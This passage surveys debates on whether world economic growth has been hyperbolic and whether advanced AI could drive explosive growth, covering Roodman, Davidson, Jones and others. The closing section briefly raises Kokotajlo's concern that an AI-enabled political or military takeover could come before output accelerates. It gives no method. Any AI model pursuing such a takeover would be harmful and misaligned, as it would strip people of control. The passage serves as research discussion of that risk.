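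Garfinkel replied that a change from one kind of economy to another could easily take a few hundred years, and needn't look like two exponential curves joined together. Part of the early rise may also have been a one-off gain from maize and potatoes, which came from the Americas and let farmers in Europe and China feed more people. Such a gain is little evidence about whether larger economies innovate faster.

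Much of Garfinkel's case rested on economic history rather than growth figures. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, which limited how much anyone could produce until fossil fuels removed that limit. If population size were the main cause of faster growth, it would also be odd that the industrial revolution began in Britain, since China was about as advanced and had something like 30 times as many people. Garfinkel noted that most prominent economic historians see the industrial revolution as a change in how growth works.

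Christiano was not persuaded, arguing that the more separate causes someone lists, the more they need to explain why all of them changed at once, since causes that change at different times produce gradual acceleration. He also thought that China might have industrialised within a few centuries of Britain, which is a short delay for a model that covers 10,000 years. Garfinkel disagreed, saying there was almost a consensus among economic historians that China was not on that path.

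Roodman mostly sided with Christiano but was more open to separate steps. He criticised Garfinkel for often testing whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's simple model, when any value above zero makes the curve diverge. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had no explicit model of the random errors, without which he could not rigorously compare how well each history fits. But Roodman found it quite plausible that growth had sped up in episodes, and his own results for the nineteenth century suggested this.

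The early data can't settle the dispute, because plausible errors in a few population figures are nearly enough to remove the acceleration before 1500. The data after 1500 are better and favour a long acceleration followed by a slowdown, which could be part of a noisy hyperbolic curve or a single drawn-out transition.

Growth could accelerate again even if it sped up in separate steps. Garfinkel thought that two past jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50%, though a hyperbolic extrapolation would put it higher. But the past jumps are very little help in predicting when another would come. In Hanson's account, the economy grew at the farming era's rate for thousands of years before industry sped it up, and the growth figures don't show how long the industrial era will last.

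## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

Anyone who thinks growth was hyperbolic for most of history has to explain why it stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. World output doubled fastest in the years up to 1970. Growth rates in the richest countries levelled off much earlier, and income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, judged that the pause in acceleration had lasted about 50 years for the world economy and 120 years for the leading countries. The world's growth rate kept rising for longer because poorer countries were catching up.

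Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that also published Roodman's work. The aim was to find out whether economics gives a good reason to rule out an AI-driven transformation of the economy this century.

### Fewer children and harder ideas

AI Impacts had raised the demographic transition as a possible cause of the slowdown. Scott Alexander, drawing on Christiano, made it central to his April 2019 essay. Once richer people began to have fewer children, extra output no longer brought more inventors. Alexander added that population would eventually have fallen below the hyperbolic curve even if nobody had chosen a smaller family, because people can only have children so fast. Machines such as tractors made up for some of the missing labour, but they didn't produce new inventions.

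Alexander dated the break to about 1960 and Davidson to about 1880. The two dates are compatible because birth rates fell first in the leading countries, which also produced most of the new technology.

But a shortage of inventors can't be the whole explanation. The number of researchers grew exponentially over the last 80 years, while income per person in the leading countries grew no faster than before, so each researcher must have added less to growth over time. A worked example from Roodman helps separate the effect of population from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

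The example has four inputs: labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology. Each starts at 1, and together they produce 1 unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough output to raise every input to 2. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output to 2, as building a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology doubles output again, to 4, because everyone can use the same idea at once.

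With four times as much output to reinvest, each input rises by 4 in the next generation, from 2 to 6. Because both inputs triple, output rises ninefold (3 × 3), from 4 to 36, after rising fourfold in the previous generation. One more generation would raise each input to 42 and output 49-fold, to 1,764.

If the number of workers stays at 1, and labour, capital and human capital matter equally, output goes from 1 to about 3.2, then 15 and then 156. This is slower, but output still grows by a larger factor each generation. Ending population growth doesn't stop the acceleration here, because a unit of output always produces the same amount of new technology, however advanced technology already is.

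### The condition for acceleration

The condition that Davidson derived from a simplified version of Roodman's model allows ideas to become harder to find. Write technology as A and let it improve at the rate

dA/dt = qA^φ Y

where q is a constant and Y is output, a fixed share of which pays for research. The parameter φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the next one. It is zero in the example above, and negative if progress makes further progress harder. To improve technology by a given percentage, research spending must rise in proportion to A^(1−φ).

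Next, let c be the combined weight in production of the inputs, other than technology, that people can increase by reinvesting output. If those inputs keep pace with output, output grows 1/(1−c) times as fast as technology. Growth accelerates if output rises faster than the cost of the next improvement, so the condition is

1/(1−c) > 1−φ

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' data on twentieth-century US research put φ at about −3. Each 1% improvement in technology then makes the next one about 4% more expensive. Whether output can keep up depends on whether it can buy more labour:

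| | c | Output gained from 1% better technology | Rise in cost of the next 1% | Does growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More output brings more labour | 0.9 | 10% | 4% | Yes |
| More output brings only more capital | 0.4 | 1.7% | 4% | No |

In the second case, growth continues at a steady rate only if the population keeps growing for other reasons. Davidson thought it about 75% likely that population growth explains recent steady growth. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow, he also expected economic growth to slow unless AI advanced a great deal. Other temporary boosts will run out too. John Fernald and Charles Jones attributed 58% of growth since 1950 to the rising share of people who do research, and that share can't rise forever.

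The demographic explanation therefore works, but only if φ is low enough. Fitting Roodman's model to data from 10,000 BC onwards gives a φ of 0.2, which would let growth accelerate even without more people, while data from AD 1000 onwards give −1.3, which would not. Davidson rejected the higher value partly because growth has not accelerated for 120 years. That is reasonable, but it makes the explanation partly circular, because the slowdown was used to choose the φ that explains it. The estimate from US research is better evidence because it comes from a separate measurement.

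Davidson also argued that growth would have kept accelerating if more output had still led to more people, even though ideas were getting harder to find. In Kremer's model with Bloom's data, growth accelerates only if land receives less than about 32% of output, just below Kremer's own generous estimate of a third.

### How AI could take the place of population growth

Alexander suggested that AI could restore the broken link, because money could buy AI researchers just as it once fed more people. In Davidson's simple version of this scenario, a company builds robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. People can reinvest output in more robots, so labour again grows with output and c returns to about 0.9. The condition in the table then holds, and growth accelerates.

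This argument requires robots to replace people in both research and the production of goods, but not to be cleverer than people. In a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines do all the research but people still have to make the goods. Growth in that model eventually slows if φ is below zero, as the US research data suggest it is. Davidson replied that automated researchers would probably work out how to automate the production of goods as well.

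Partial automation could restart the acceleration if it went far enough. In one model Davidson examined, growth accelerates without limit once capital's share of income passes about 75% in both production and research. The share was about 40% when he wrote. He gave this threshold limited weight because it disappears in more general models, where machines can become better or worse substitutes for workers. He put most weight on models that divide the economy into separate tasks, where growth depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. In these models, a single burst of automation raises growth only temporarily.

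Automation can also raise growth without any feedback from output to technology. Suppose machines improve by 1% a year whatever happens to the economy, and the number of workers is fixed. In a model based on Hanson's work, output grows by about 0.7% a year if capital has a weight of 0.4, and by 9% if full automation raises that weight to 0.9. Even the higher rate is far below explosive growth, which Davidson defined as GWP growth above 30% a year. Hanson's own version reaches 45% because he assumed that computer productivity doubles every two years.

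### From Roodman's curve to a probability

Davidson did not think Roodman's extrapolation was a good forecast on its own. The underlying theory assumes that more output brings more people, which stopped being true in the leading countries around 1880. The fitted curve also overestimated current growth. But if AI could replace workers, the assumption would hold again, and Davidson thought the theory would then be a reason to expect explosive growth.

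To correct for the high starting point, he built a variant that begins from actual recent growth. Each time output rises by 60%, the variant multiplies the growth rate by a ratio drawn at random from those seen in the past, with more weight on recent ones. Davidson also refitted both models after removing the older data. The table shows the median date for the first year of explosive growth:

| First year of data | Roodman's model | Davidson's variant |
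|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 2043 | 2093 |
| AD 1 | 2051 | 2092 |
| 1300 | 2098 | 2089 |
| 1600 | 2171 | 2117 |
| 1800 | 2213 | 2302 |

Roodman's model fits the three shortest series badly, so those dates are very rough. Even so, the early date in the top row clearly depends on the contrast between modern growth and the much slower growth of earlier centuries. With data from 1800 onwards, the scaling exponent B is only 0.03, so the modelled growth is almost exponential.

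Davidson's probability instead came mainly from growth theory and forecasts of AI. He put the chance of explosive growth this century above 10%, reasoning that sufficiently advanced AI had a more than 30% chance of arriving in time and, if it did, a more than one-third chance of causing explosive growth. In an appendix, he gave a best guess of about 30%. He multiplied a 45% chance that by 2080 AI could do any job a top professional could do remotely, an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unexpected obstacle would prevent it. This gives 27%, and other causes of explosive growth add about 1%.

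He wrote that on another day his answer might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60%. The 45% is the figure most likely to have changed since 2021, because it rests on forecasts made before the rapid progress that followed. Raising it to 90% and keeping the other figures the same would roughly double the total.

In a 2018 survey by Christensen, growth experts' average forecast for growth in output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and none of them gave even a 10% chance to average growth above 6%. Davidson regarded this as the best evidence from conventional forecasting against explosive growth. But Christensen showed the experts growth figures only from 1900 onwards and did not ask them about AI. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

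AI researchers were more open to full automation. In a 2017 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, they gave it about a 30% or 60% chance by 2080, depending on how the question was worded. Davidson used that survey, but the body of his report does not mention AI Impacts' analyses of growth. Roodman's article does not mention AI Impacts either, and names Kremer and Hanson as influences. The similarities may come from shared sources, and there is no evidence that AI Impacts' growth analyses influenced either work.

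### Would 30% growth be possible in practice?

The economist Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 model, reviewed Davidson's report and thought growth of 30% a year "very unlikely". He objected to the argument that growth might rise tenfold because it had already done so, from 0.3% to 3%. The ratio depends heavily on the starting point. If early growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones thought history showed only that growth can rise by about three percentage points.

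Davidson accepted part of this, but replied that the same reasoning would have misled an economist in 1600. Growth had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points by then, so a rise to 3% would have seemed impossible. His reply is a good answer to anyone who would rule out 30% growth just because it has never happened, but it doesn't show that such growth is likely.

Jones also asked what 30% annual growth would involve. Income would double about every two and a half years, so it would rise roughly 1,000-fold in 25 years, or ten doublings. In all of history, US income per person has reached only about 100 times the minimum needed to survive, which is fewer than seven doublings. People would have to replace most buildings, vehicles and machines within a few years, and the owners of the old equipment would try to stop them.

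Davidson answered that average income could rise a hundredfold without much new infrastructure if everyone lived like people who now spend $1 million a year. This is hard to accept, since living that way would require new houses. More convincingly, he also suggested that copies of an expert AI could provide medical advice, teaching or software to everyone and guide less skilled workers through practical jobs, all with much less new equipment.

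The most serious objection is that bottlenecks could limit growth. As an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy, so the industries that improve slowly determine overall growth. Jones mentioned a farmer in Illinois who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Agriculture once made up about half of US output, but after two centuries of such progress its share is a few percent. Computing power per dollar has grown by more than 30% a year without speeding up economic growth.

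Automating a job may not remove the bottleneck either. A self-driving car replaces the driver, but the journey takes just as long, and more cars could make the traffic worse. Research has similar limits, since a theory may still have to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator to test it. Jones added that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work, a claim that has held up much less well than his points about traffic and experiments.

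Davidson replied that a bottleneck might not limit growth for a long time, and that growth could be explosive until then. How long depends on how much of the work machines can do. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and machines take over nine of them at almost no cost. The same workforce can make at most ten times as much, because each unit still needs an hour of human work. At 30% growth a year, output would reach that limit in just under nine years. Davidson's 30% probability is for explosive growth that lasts more than ten years, which means a nearly 14-fold rise in output. On these assumptions, machines would have to do about 93% of the work. That share would be lower if people switched to products that need less human labour, and higher if they insisted on human carers or teachers.

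Acceleration could also end in collapse. In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output took off as before, then collapsed as the resources ran out. He did not treat this as a forecast, because the people in the model never change their behaviour in response to shortages.

### What the growth figures can show

The steady growth of recent years is evidence against Roodman's curve, but it has little bearing on Davidson's claim, which concerns AI that can replace people in nearly all work. In some of the models he studied, growth takes decades to reach 30% even after such AI arrives, because people first have to build enough machines. He expected this to take years rather than decades.

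More detailed figures might give an earlier warning. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests, based on trends such as productivity, wages and capital's share of income. On US data up to 2014, five showed no movement towards explosive growth, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before 2040, but not to doubt it in the second half of the century. The tests could also miss a technology that was still a small part of the economy in 2014.

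Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI Impacts' study of doubling times, thinks that world output is a poor guide to AI's most important effects. He is mainly concerned with the point after which people can do little to prevent a disaster. Output rises only after companies have built products, factories and supply chains around a new ability, and a political or military takeover could take less time. A takeover could also happen while AI was still expensive. A system that costs $1 million a day is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a government or a political faction might pay for its advice. The point Kokotajlo is concerned with could therefore come before the economy doubles fast enough to meet Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff.

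Kokotajlo's historical example was the European empires, which conquered much of the world before global growth took off. A commenter replied that growth in the leading countries had already sped up by then. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that this weakened the example and that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output. But he thought most of his argument applied to those countries too, because even there it takes time to turn a new ability into higher output.
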